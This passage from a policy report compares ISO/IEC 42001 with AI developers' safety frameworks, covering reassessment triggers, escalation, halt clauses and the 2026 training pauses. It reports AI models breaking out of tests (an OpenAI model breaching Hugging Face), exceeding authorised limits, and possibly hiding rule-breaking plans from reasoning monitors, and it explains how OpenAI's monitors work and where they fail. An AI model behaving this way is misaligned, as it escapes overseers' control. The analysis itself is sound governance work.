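OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial increase in ability. OpenAI also commits to assessing an unfinished model if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. The model may already have been in use for some time before that determination. Anthropic's next risk report must also assess whether the company's decisions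 to use such models internally still seem reasonable.

Underestimating a model's ability early on can leave it unmonitored. During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

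OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system samples every token a model processes, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and requires about 20 per cent more computation. This is a much faster trigger than any periodic report. OpenAI still has to estimate whether a new model meets this threshold, but comparing it with a model the company already knows should be easier than predicting whether it could break out of a test.

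### Fixed intervals and fast progress

Suppose the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, so that after *m* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/4. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and consider a model able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds about half the time.

| Time between assessments | Growth in task length | A model that started with one-hour tasks |
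|---|---|---|
| 3 months (shortest gap between Anthropic's risk reports) | 1.7-fold | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 6 months (longest gap) | 2.8-fold | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 1 year (between audits) | 8-fold | 8 hours |
| 3 years (life of a certificate) | 512-fold | 512 hours, or about 13 working weeks |

Between two annual audits, a model could rise from below Anthropic's old two-to-eight-hour early-warning range to the top of it. Anthropic publishes risk reports every six months, but a report may describe the company's models as they were 30 days before publication. The public information could therefore be seven months old just before the next report, and task length would have grown 3.4-fold.

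The calculation extrapolates one contested measure, whose results depend on which tasks researchers choose. Researchers tend to choose software tasks that are easy to score, and there are few good tests of very long tasks. The three-year figure is especially sensitive to the assumed doubling time. If doubling took seven months, growth would be about 3-fold over one year and 35-fold over three.

Task length is not a measure of risk either. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on what it knows, what it can access and which safeguards surround it. An annual audit may be frequent enough to check a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models. The example is mainly a warning to customers not to treat a valid certificate as recent evidence about the models themselves.

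### When the rules themselves need revising

A new assessment is of little use if its threshold is out of date. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 is due for review by the end of 2028, although the committee can act sooner.

Safety frameworks can change much faster, but few events oblige a company to change one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds an update policy in all 12 frameworks it compares, while Pistillo repeats a criticism that frameworks lack clear mechanisms for regular updates. Both can be right, because a company can promise to keep its framework current without specifying what would force it to act. Anthropic did specify a trigger in March 2025, when it committed to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. In version 3.4 of its policy, it promises more generally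 to update the policy as it learns more.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching those levels. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model, Astra, might already meet the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had foreseen the need for new rules 16 months earlier, but had not finished them when the evidence arrived. A fixed revision date, or an early-warning threshold that triggered a revision, would have made it start sooner.

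### Better tools for an old model

A model can become more useful to an attacker without any further training. Suppose it finds a way into a computer system in 5 per cent of attempts, and someone builds a tool that makes it try 50 times and checks each result. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 92 per cent. A rule that requires a new assessment only after further training would not apply to this change.

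Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy accounted for new tools for existing models, because its six-month limit applied to those models as well as new ones. It also required testers to forecast whether better tools would bring a model closer to a threshold before the next round of testing. Version 3.4 does not clearly require a separate analysis when an existing model gets a new tool, because its rule for public models applies when Anthropic deploys a model. The next risk report should cover the change, since it includes every model publicly available at the time.

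OpenAI treats any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. It promises to watch for better techniques and to reassess its tests "as needed". If OpenAI adds a powerful tool to its own product, that may count as a significant change in deployment. But when outsiders build the tool, OpenAI has deployed nothing new, so a new assessment depends on its staff noticing the tool.

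A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could treat new tools as significant changes that trigger a new risk assessment, and a careful company would. Otherwise, it might not consider the risks of those tools until its next planned assessment.

### Thresholds that tests can no longer rule out

As models approach a threshold, test results may become inconclusive. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

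The rule became harder to apply in February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic determined that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was the lower of its two research thresholds at the time. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic did not declare the threshold passed, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

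A critic could call this a way around the rule, since a company that finds its own evidence too subjective has arguably failed to make its case. In Anthropic's defence, the report included much of the argument about misaligned models that the company would have had to make after passing the threshold. By making each clearly more capable model the trigger for a report, Anthropic also avoided having to decide first whether the model had passed the threshold.

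Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the old policy with version 3.0. Under version 3.4, automated research reaches the threshold "if we determine that" one of the two conditions holds. An unclear result no longer counts as positive by default. Anthropic can still act as a precaution on a doubling of progress that it expects but has not yet observed. Risk reports are also due whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so less now depends on whether it has.

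ISO/IEC 42001 has no default for unclear results. A company could write one into its risk criteria, and auditors would then have a rule to hold the company to.

### When the company judges its own trigger

The party that would have to do the extra work usually decides whether a trigger has gone off.

| Instrument | Wording that starts an assessment | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | "significant changes" | The company, with auditors checking afterwards |
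| Anthropic, version 2.2 | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | Anthropic, by measurement |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "significantly more capable" | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | OpenAI, with its Safety Advisory Group deciding unclear cases |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | "exceptional increase in capabilities" | Google DeepMind |

Of the companies in the table, only the certified one can expect an outsider to question its decision on a regular schedule. That might happen a year later, and the outsider would ask only whether the company followed its own criteria. Anthropic's annual compliance review could similarly check whether Anthropic followed its policy. A reviewer could easily check whether a risk report came out within six months, but would struggle to show that a new model was "significantly" more capable if Anthropic had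 concluded otherwise.

Anthropic's trigger for outside review has the same weakness. Its policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. The board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the omissions are serious enough. But a model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research.

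In August 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, so its policy did not require it to commission an outside review of that conclusion. METR examined the question at Anthropic's invitation and later found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The Trust could have requested a review whatever Anthropic concluded, and this power is the policy's main protection against a company wrongly deciding that no review is required.

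In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it had just concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not. This leaves a smaller doubt about whether a report on Mythos 5.2 needs external review. The rule on compulsory review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so on a literal reading it might not apply. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists external review among its plans for when it reaches the threshold, so it will probably commission a review anyway. It could remove the doubt by making review compulsory once it has declared the threshold met, whichever models the report covers.

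## Escalation and halting

Escalation means reporting a finding to someone with the authority to act on it, while halting means stopping an activity, and either can happen without the other. A chief executive may read a tester's warning and let the training run continue, or an engineer may stop the run before any senior manager has heard of the problem.

ISO/IEC 42001 has several requirements on escalation but none that sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. Company safety frameworks cover both escalation and halting, although most of their halt clauses allow the company to avoid halting. Companies stopped work several times in 2026, usually because managers chose to. A company cited a clause as the reason only once.

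### How a concern reaches management under ISO/IEC 42001

The standard provides several ways for concerns to reach management. One is a control in Annex A that calls for a process for reporting concerns about the company's AI systems. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, protection from reprisals, and staff with the power to investigate and to alert management promptly. This is only guidance, so an auditor could not record a nonconformity just because a company's reporting channel was not anonymous.

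Internal audit is more formal. The company must choose impartial auditors and report their results to the relevant managers. For any nonconformity, clause 10 requires the company to contain the problem, deal with the consequences and later check whether the correction worked. Top management must also review the whole system at planned intervals, using information that includes audit results and trends in nonconformities.

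Clause 6 also requires managers designated by the company to approve the plan for treating its AI risks and to accept whatever risk remains. After an accident, an investigator could therefore find out who accepted the risk.

None of these requirements obliges the company to report a finding beyond top management, which the standard defines as the person or group that directs the organisation at the highest level. At a frontier developer, that may be the chief executive who wants to release the model. The standard does not require the company to tell its board of directors or a regulator.

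It also sets few deadlines. If a tester found a dangerous ability in March and the next management review was in June, the company could wait until June and still satisfy the clause on management review. The new risk assessment that follows a significant change should bring the finding up sooner, but the company decides which changes are significant.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gives many of the formal duties to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who judges risk reports with the chief executive, approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, checks major contracts against the policy, interprets the policy, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thought the officer had misread a threshold might therefore have to complain to the officer.

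Anthropic reduces this problem by offering staff at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, one recipient must be a board member. Staff can report anonymously, and the company promises to investigate promptly and to protect them from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help employees who are unsure and may not want to make a formal accusation.

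Those channels are for breaches of the policy. An employee who believes the company followed the policy but still reached a dangerous conclusion can instead comment on the draft risk report, if the company has asked for their feedback. The comments go with the report to the chief executive and the officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

By then the executives have decided, and neither the board nor the Trust ordinarily has a vote. The board could still intervene, because it appoints the chief executive, but it would probably hesitate to use such a general power over a single release. The policy also has no tiebreaker if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Read literally, it requires both to approve, which would let the officer block a release, though the officer is also a company employee.

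OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI states that its leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, "can approve or reject these recommendations". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a further assurance that the committee could halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would allow it.

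| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the remaining risk under ISO/IEC 42001 | Managers the company designates | Top management |
| Approving an ordinary risk report at Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general powers |
| Approving a risk report that relies heavily on competitors' risks at Anthropic | Chief executive, officer, board and Trust | Any of them can withhold approval |
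| Releasing a frontier model at OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |

One executive can overrule OpenAI's safety advisers, while Anthropic requires a second person to sign off. But OpenAI's board committee has a more explicit power to stop a release than Anthropic's policy gives its board. How effective either board can be depends on whether its directors learn of a problem in time and are willing to cost the company money.

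### Findings that nobody sees

A reporting channel only helps if someone notices the problem. Before the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the resulting data, according to *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

The monitoring that OpenAI has since made compulsory for its most capable models also escalates problems much faster. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These check the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. Likely violations of critical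 security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This links escalation directly to a halt, and the activity stops if the result is unclear. If the alert itself takes 30 minutes, the activity could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That is slow for software but very fast compared with a quarterly report to a board. The people who receive the alert can also act without waiting for the chief executive.

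However, the rule works only if the monitors detect the problem. OpenAI officials acknowledged to Reuters open questions about reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and some early research suggests that models may omit plans to break rules from that reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers also check the model's internal activity, but a model that neither wrote down its plan nor set off the classifiers would not trigger the 30-minute rule.

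### Suspending and withdrawing a certificate

A certification body's strongest sanction is to withdraw the certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it must suspend a certificate if the company persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, does not allow audits as often as required, or asks for a suspension. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, normally for no more than six months. If the company solves the problem, the certification body restores the certificate. Otherwise it withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope.

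The company can appeal, and the certification body must give the appeal to people who took no part in the audit or the decision. After a withdrawal, the company has to stop advertising itself as certified, but it can go on training and releasing models.

Narrowing a certificate's scope may have a perverse effect. Suppose a certificate covers both a developer's training operation and its chat product, and the auditors find serious, repeated failures in training. The certification body could remove training from the scope and leave a valid certificate for the chat product. Customers who read the new scope would see the change, but many would see only that the company was still certified. The auditors would also stop examining the part of the company that most needed it.

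Suspending and then withdrawing a certificate can take a long time. If a company began ignoring its own risk process just after a surveillance audit, the auditors might not find out for a year. If the certification body then gave the company three months to correct the failure, suspended the certificate for six months when the company did not, and then withdrew it, the withdrawal would come 21 months after the failure began. A complaint from someone who knew about the failure could lead to an earlier audit.

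A developer whose customers require a certificate could lose sales if the certifier suspends it, and this may be enough to make the developer's managers fix a neglected process. The threat of suspension gives them much less reason to stop a dangerous but well-documented training run, because the run might not put the certificate at risk.

### Whether ISO/IEC 42001 ever requires a halt

Three parts of the standard come close to requiring a halt. Clause 6 requires the company to compare each risk with its criteria and choose how to treat it. One recognised treatment is to avoid the risk by not starting the activity or by stopping it. But the company writes the criteria itself and may choose another treatment, such as adding a filter.

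The Annex A control on deployment calls on the company to have a deployment plan and to ensure that the system meets the appropriate requirements before deployment. A company could therefore receive a nonconformity if it deployed a model that had failed the company's own release tests. The control does not specify what the tests must measure or what score is too dangerous, and it does not cover the model's training.

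Clause 10 requires the company to control and correct a nonconformity, and sometimes the only sensible way to do so would be to stop the affected system. If a company discovered that its monitoring had been off for a month, an auditor might reasonably ask why it had kept the system running. But the obligation comes from the broken process, so clause 10 might not apply if the monitoring had worked and shown that the model was dangerous.

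ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a company to halt at a set level of risk. It can make a company follow a halt rule the company has adopted, since auditors check whether companies keep to their own policies. Auditors would have nothing to enforce if the company had no such rule or had amended it before the audit.

### What the safety frameworks promise to stop

The companies' halt clauses differ in whether they stop release, development or both, and in how firmly they commit the company.

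If a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, the highest level of danger in OpenAI's framework, the company requires "safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework's table of thresholds also directs OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing a standard and meeting it, and its own leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

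This clause replaced simpler ones. In the trial framework of December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. When the second version appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing High-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This is partly because the new levels describe what a model can do, so a model can be at High and still be fairly safe behind good protections. But the new version also replaces the fixed limit on remaining risk with the company's own judgment of whether it has reduced the risk "sufficiently".

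Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, is less firm. If a model reaches an alert threshold and the available protections may not be enough, the company's response may involve "putting deployment or further development on hold", but the framework does not require this. It is stricter about release than about development, because one of the company's governance bodies must approve the safety case before a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level becomes generally available.

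Meta's 2025 framework has the bluntest halting rules. The company does not release a model at the High level, and at the Critical level the instruction is "Stop development". But a model reaches Critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment. If Meta's staff believed a new filter would work, the model would not be Critical and development could continue.

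### Exceptions for what competitors do

All four companies allow for the possibility that a competitor behaves less carefully, though they do so in different ways.

| Framework | What it can stop | How competitors' conduct can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Training and deployment without the required safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
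| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Development and deployment of "highly capable" models | The duty to delay applies only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Release at High; development at Critical | OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (2025) | Deployment or development, at the company's discretion | Adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
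| Meta (2025) | Release at High; development at Critical | A danger that other tools already create does not count as uniquely enabled |

Before OpenAI can use its exception to lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a similar Critical-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The exception is therefore narrower than Fortune's summary, which described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing even a Critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions are sensible, particularly the public acknowledgement. But if two companies each stay only slightly more careful than the other was last month, both can end up with much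 weaker safeguards than they started with.

Meta doesn't need a separate exception, because its definition of Critical excludes dangers that a competitor's model already creates. This exclusion is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a second model with the same ability might prevent little harm. But if every developer applied it, the least careful one could remove the others' reason to stop.

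### How Anthropic's halt clause changed

Anthropic's commitment to halting became more dependent on what competitors did. Its first policy, from September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote, under which it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

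The original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards remained strict. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not available, it would replace the deployed model with a less capable one and pause training comparable models until their security was adequate.

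Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the commitments on delay into an appendix about competitors. Version 3.4 keeps them there and describes two situations in which the company must delay development and deployment as needed. Both involve highly capable models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained before going ahead, but this duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs five months to secure its model. The duty would hold it back for at most three months, and it could then resume with two months of security work left.

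In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments for the models' safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protections.

This leaves out the situation that most worries people who favour a pause. If several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell how careful it is, Anthropic has no duty to delay. At most, its board and the Trust would have to approve the risk report. The evidence that would trigger a duty to delay may also be hard to get. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic presumably faces the same difficulty, although embedded evaluators might one day supply some of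 the evidence.

In response to readers' comments, Anthropic revised the text in April 2026 to state more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. This freedom is worth having, but any company has it without a written policy. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, and version 3.4 adds that the company "would strongly consider" a pause even in situations the appendix does not cover.

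### The argument over the unilateral pledge

Anthropic defends dropping the pledge by pointing to the collective-action problem cited in its policy. It argues that a company that halts alone lets less careful developers set the pace and loses its own ability to do safety research. It accepts that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Its chief executive has made a related argument about the whole field. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Amodei still wants development to slow down. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a serious statement from someone with the power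 to act on it, but it is also a personal judgement that he could revise at any time, and it gives a reviewer nothing to check.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, objected that version 3 gives up Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. He included the change in a list of actions he thought were at odds with Anthropic's image as a careful company. Thezvi, who reprinted Amodei's reply, summarises Amodei's defence of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei also listed costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety and argued that this record outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

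The list rebuts the charge that Anthropic never makes sacrifices, but making sacrifices voluntarily is different from committing to make them. Outsiders valued the original pledge because it was supposed to hold even when stopping became expensive and managers no longer wanted to stop. Flexibility helps a company avoid necessary halts as much as pointless ones.

Anthropic has a good defence. The old policy already had an exception for reckless competitors, so it never guaranteed a halt in the situation Anthropic describes. The company was also free to amend the pledge, and eventually did. A promise that a company would drop under pressure may be worse than none, because outsiders rely on it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes roughly this view. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not follow in practice, though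 it raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The old exception also weakens Anthropic's case. If the policy already allowed the company to respond to a reckless rival, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and relied on the exception when needed. To do so, it would have had to show that a particular competitor had passed a threshold without adequate safeguards, whereas under the new text, someone who wants Anthropic to delay has to show that one of the two special situations applies. This shift in the burden of proof was probably the most important practical effect of the rewrite.

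Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes the more fundamental objection that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build the most advanced AI, and argues that even its best practices remain inadequate. On this view, Anthropic helped create the danger from competitors, so that danger cannot fully excuse it from stopping. How convincing this is depends on what the other developers would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

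### The halts of 2026

Companies did stop work in 2026, several times and at some cost. These halts show how much depended on written clauses.

| When and who | What stopped | Written clause or management's choice |
|---|---|---|
| February to June, Anthropic | General release of Mythos-class models | Choice |
| August, OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Clause for the Critical level, applied as a precaution |
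| August, OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Choice |
| August, Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and external cybersecurity tests | Choice |
| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Choice |
| September, OpenAI | Planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably choice, though a clause may have applied |
| November, Anthropic | General releases, and the start of training for its next model | Choice |

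Several of these halts followed incidents in which AI models went beyond their permitted limits during training or testing.

In his reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Until then it offered them to selected partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic a significant part of its several-month lead. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so the halt clauses did not require the delay. The delay is good evidence for Amodei's claim that Anthropic will make sacrifices without a rule. It also shows that the rules did not cover a danger that the company thought serious enough to justify it.

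### Astra and the Critical clause

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the clearest case of a developer applying a halt clause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security.

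OpenAI applied the clause before the framework required it to. The clause covers a model that reaches the threshold, and the company had found only that it could not rule out that its model had done so. Waiting for certainty would have meant continuing to run a possibly dangerous model under weaker security.

The halt was only partial, according to Help Net Security. Some training and evaluation already met the new security standards and could continue, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused until OpenAI had moved them to better-protected systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Reuters, in a less detailed story carried by The Standard, reported that OpenAI had paused Astra's training. According to its later post *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September and two days later began releasing it to selected customers, with restrictions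 on its cyber abilities.

Whether this was a success depends on what one expects from the clause. It made OpenAI spend money and time on security before continuing, as promised in the framework. It did not keep a Critical model off the market for long, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Outsiders would need access to the new systems to tell whether four weeks was enough.

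### OpenAI's other pauses in August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. This was in effect a staged review, with the results of each smaller step informing the decision to proceed. OpenAI later stated in *Path to Astra* that it resumed the largest run on 28 August.

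OpenAI presented the slowdown mainly as a decision about its own standards, saying "we wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards" (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It gave Astra as one of two reasons for its new urgency, so the Critical clause was part of the context. But the pause also covered models that OpenAI had not placed near the Critical level, and the framework did not specify a two-week pause or single out the largest run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

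OpenAI had already made another stop after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for tasks that could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual tasks before letting them resume. This was sensible because harmless work did not have to wait for the most dangerous work to become safe. The 30-minute rule for alerts gives staff a standing way to stop a single activity, so not every problem requires a company-wide pause.

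In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later described this as a difficult choice that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Their account mentions no clause that required the pause. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That is a condition of sorts, but only OpenAI could say when it had been met. On 1 December it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

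Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. At its higher levels, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users, so the Safety Advisory Group could have concluded that the model did not qualify for release. But the reported reason was the test result, not a requirement of the framework, so the decision was probably management's choice. If the framework had required it, OpenAI would have had good reason to tell the public, because this would have been strong evidence that the framework works.

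### Anthropic's pauses in August and November

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Pausing only the higher-risk ones let other training continue.

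Anthropic's policy did not require the pause. Both of its duties to delay concern highly capable models, and in August the company maintained that it had no such models. The pause was the kind of precaution that the policy leaves to the company's discretion.

The November halt is harder to classify. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it.

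Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, partly based on forecasts, so it may well have considered a highly capable model imminent. In that case, the duty to delay would have applied if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It probably lacked that evidence, because OpenAI was developing models of a similar standard. The delay therefore seems to have been voluntary, as Amodei described it, although it served the same purpose as the clause.

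Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. This measure is small but unusually clear, because a reviewer could check it by comparing two dates, without deciding whether the company's lead was "significant" or its safeguards "sufficient".

### What voluntary halts can show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped important work without an agreement that the other would do the same, which suggests that one company can stop despite competition. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks when it delayed its next model, and investors had reason to want faster growth.

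However, most of the pauses of known length lasted weeks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks and 27 per cent in six. A company can recover from a delay of that size fairly easily, so such pauses provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year, which might let a rival overtake it completely. The limited release of Mythos lasted about four months, but Anthropic could still use the models itself and offer them to partners.

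Outsiders also have trouble checking a voluntary halt. OpenAI did not tell Reuters when its two-week slowdown had begun. If a company announces only that it has paused its "most capable" models, a reader cannot tell which models it means or how much other training continues. A written clause would solve this only if it defined the activity to stop and gave an outsider the means to confirm that it had stopped.

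Both companies now favour rules that would also apply to their competitors. Altman and Brockman propose a series of capability thresholds, with each developer required to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each one. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They suggest perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text, as one of the measures. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

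In its roadmap of 19 October, Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The roadmap suggests that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research. Such an addition would fill a gap in existing halt clauses, most of which depend on the abilities of a particular model. A shared rule would also remove much of the reason for exceptions based on competitors' conduct, provided someone could enforce it. Amodei wants legislation to do so, while Webtekno notes that Altman and Brockman proposed no enforcement mechanism.

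## Which governance functions each instrument can formalise

Formalising a governance function means writing it down as a requirement that someone else can check. The requirement must be stable enough to still make sense when the check takes place, and meeting it must leave evidence that an auditor can inspect. The company and the auditor must also agree on what counts as meeting it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on future models meets all three conditions, but its duty to delay while it has a "significant lead" does not. A test score leaves excellent evidence, but it is useless as a requirement once every new model gets full marks.

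### Twelve functions

In the table below, a function is checkable if an outsider with access to the company's records could tell whether the company had done what the text requires. The clause numbers come from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an unaltered national edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The framework examples come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose texts are among the most detailed.

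| Function | Which instrument makes it checkable | Standard | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and resources | Both for roles; mainly the standard for resources | 5.3, 7.1 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Document control | Standard | 7.5 | Little beyond a record of changes to the framework itself |
| Internal audit | Standard | 9.2 | Microsoft refers to "independent internal audit"; most have nothing |
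| Correction of faults | Standard | 10.2 | Anthropic promises to investigate reported violations |
| Suppliers | Standard | Annex A, third-party and customer relationships | Mostly limited to security |
| Risk identification | Both, for known risks | 6.1.2, 6.1.4 | A list of dangers chosen in advance |
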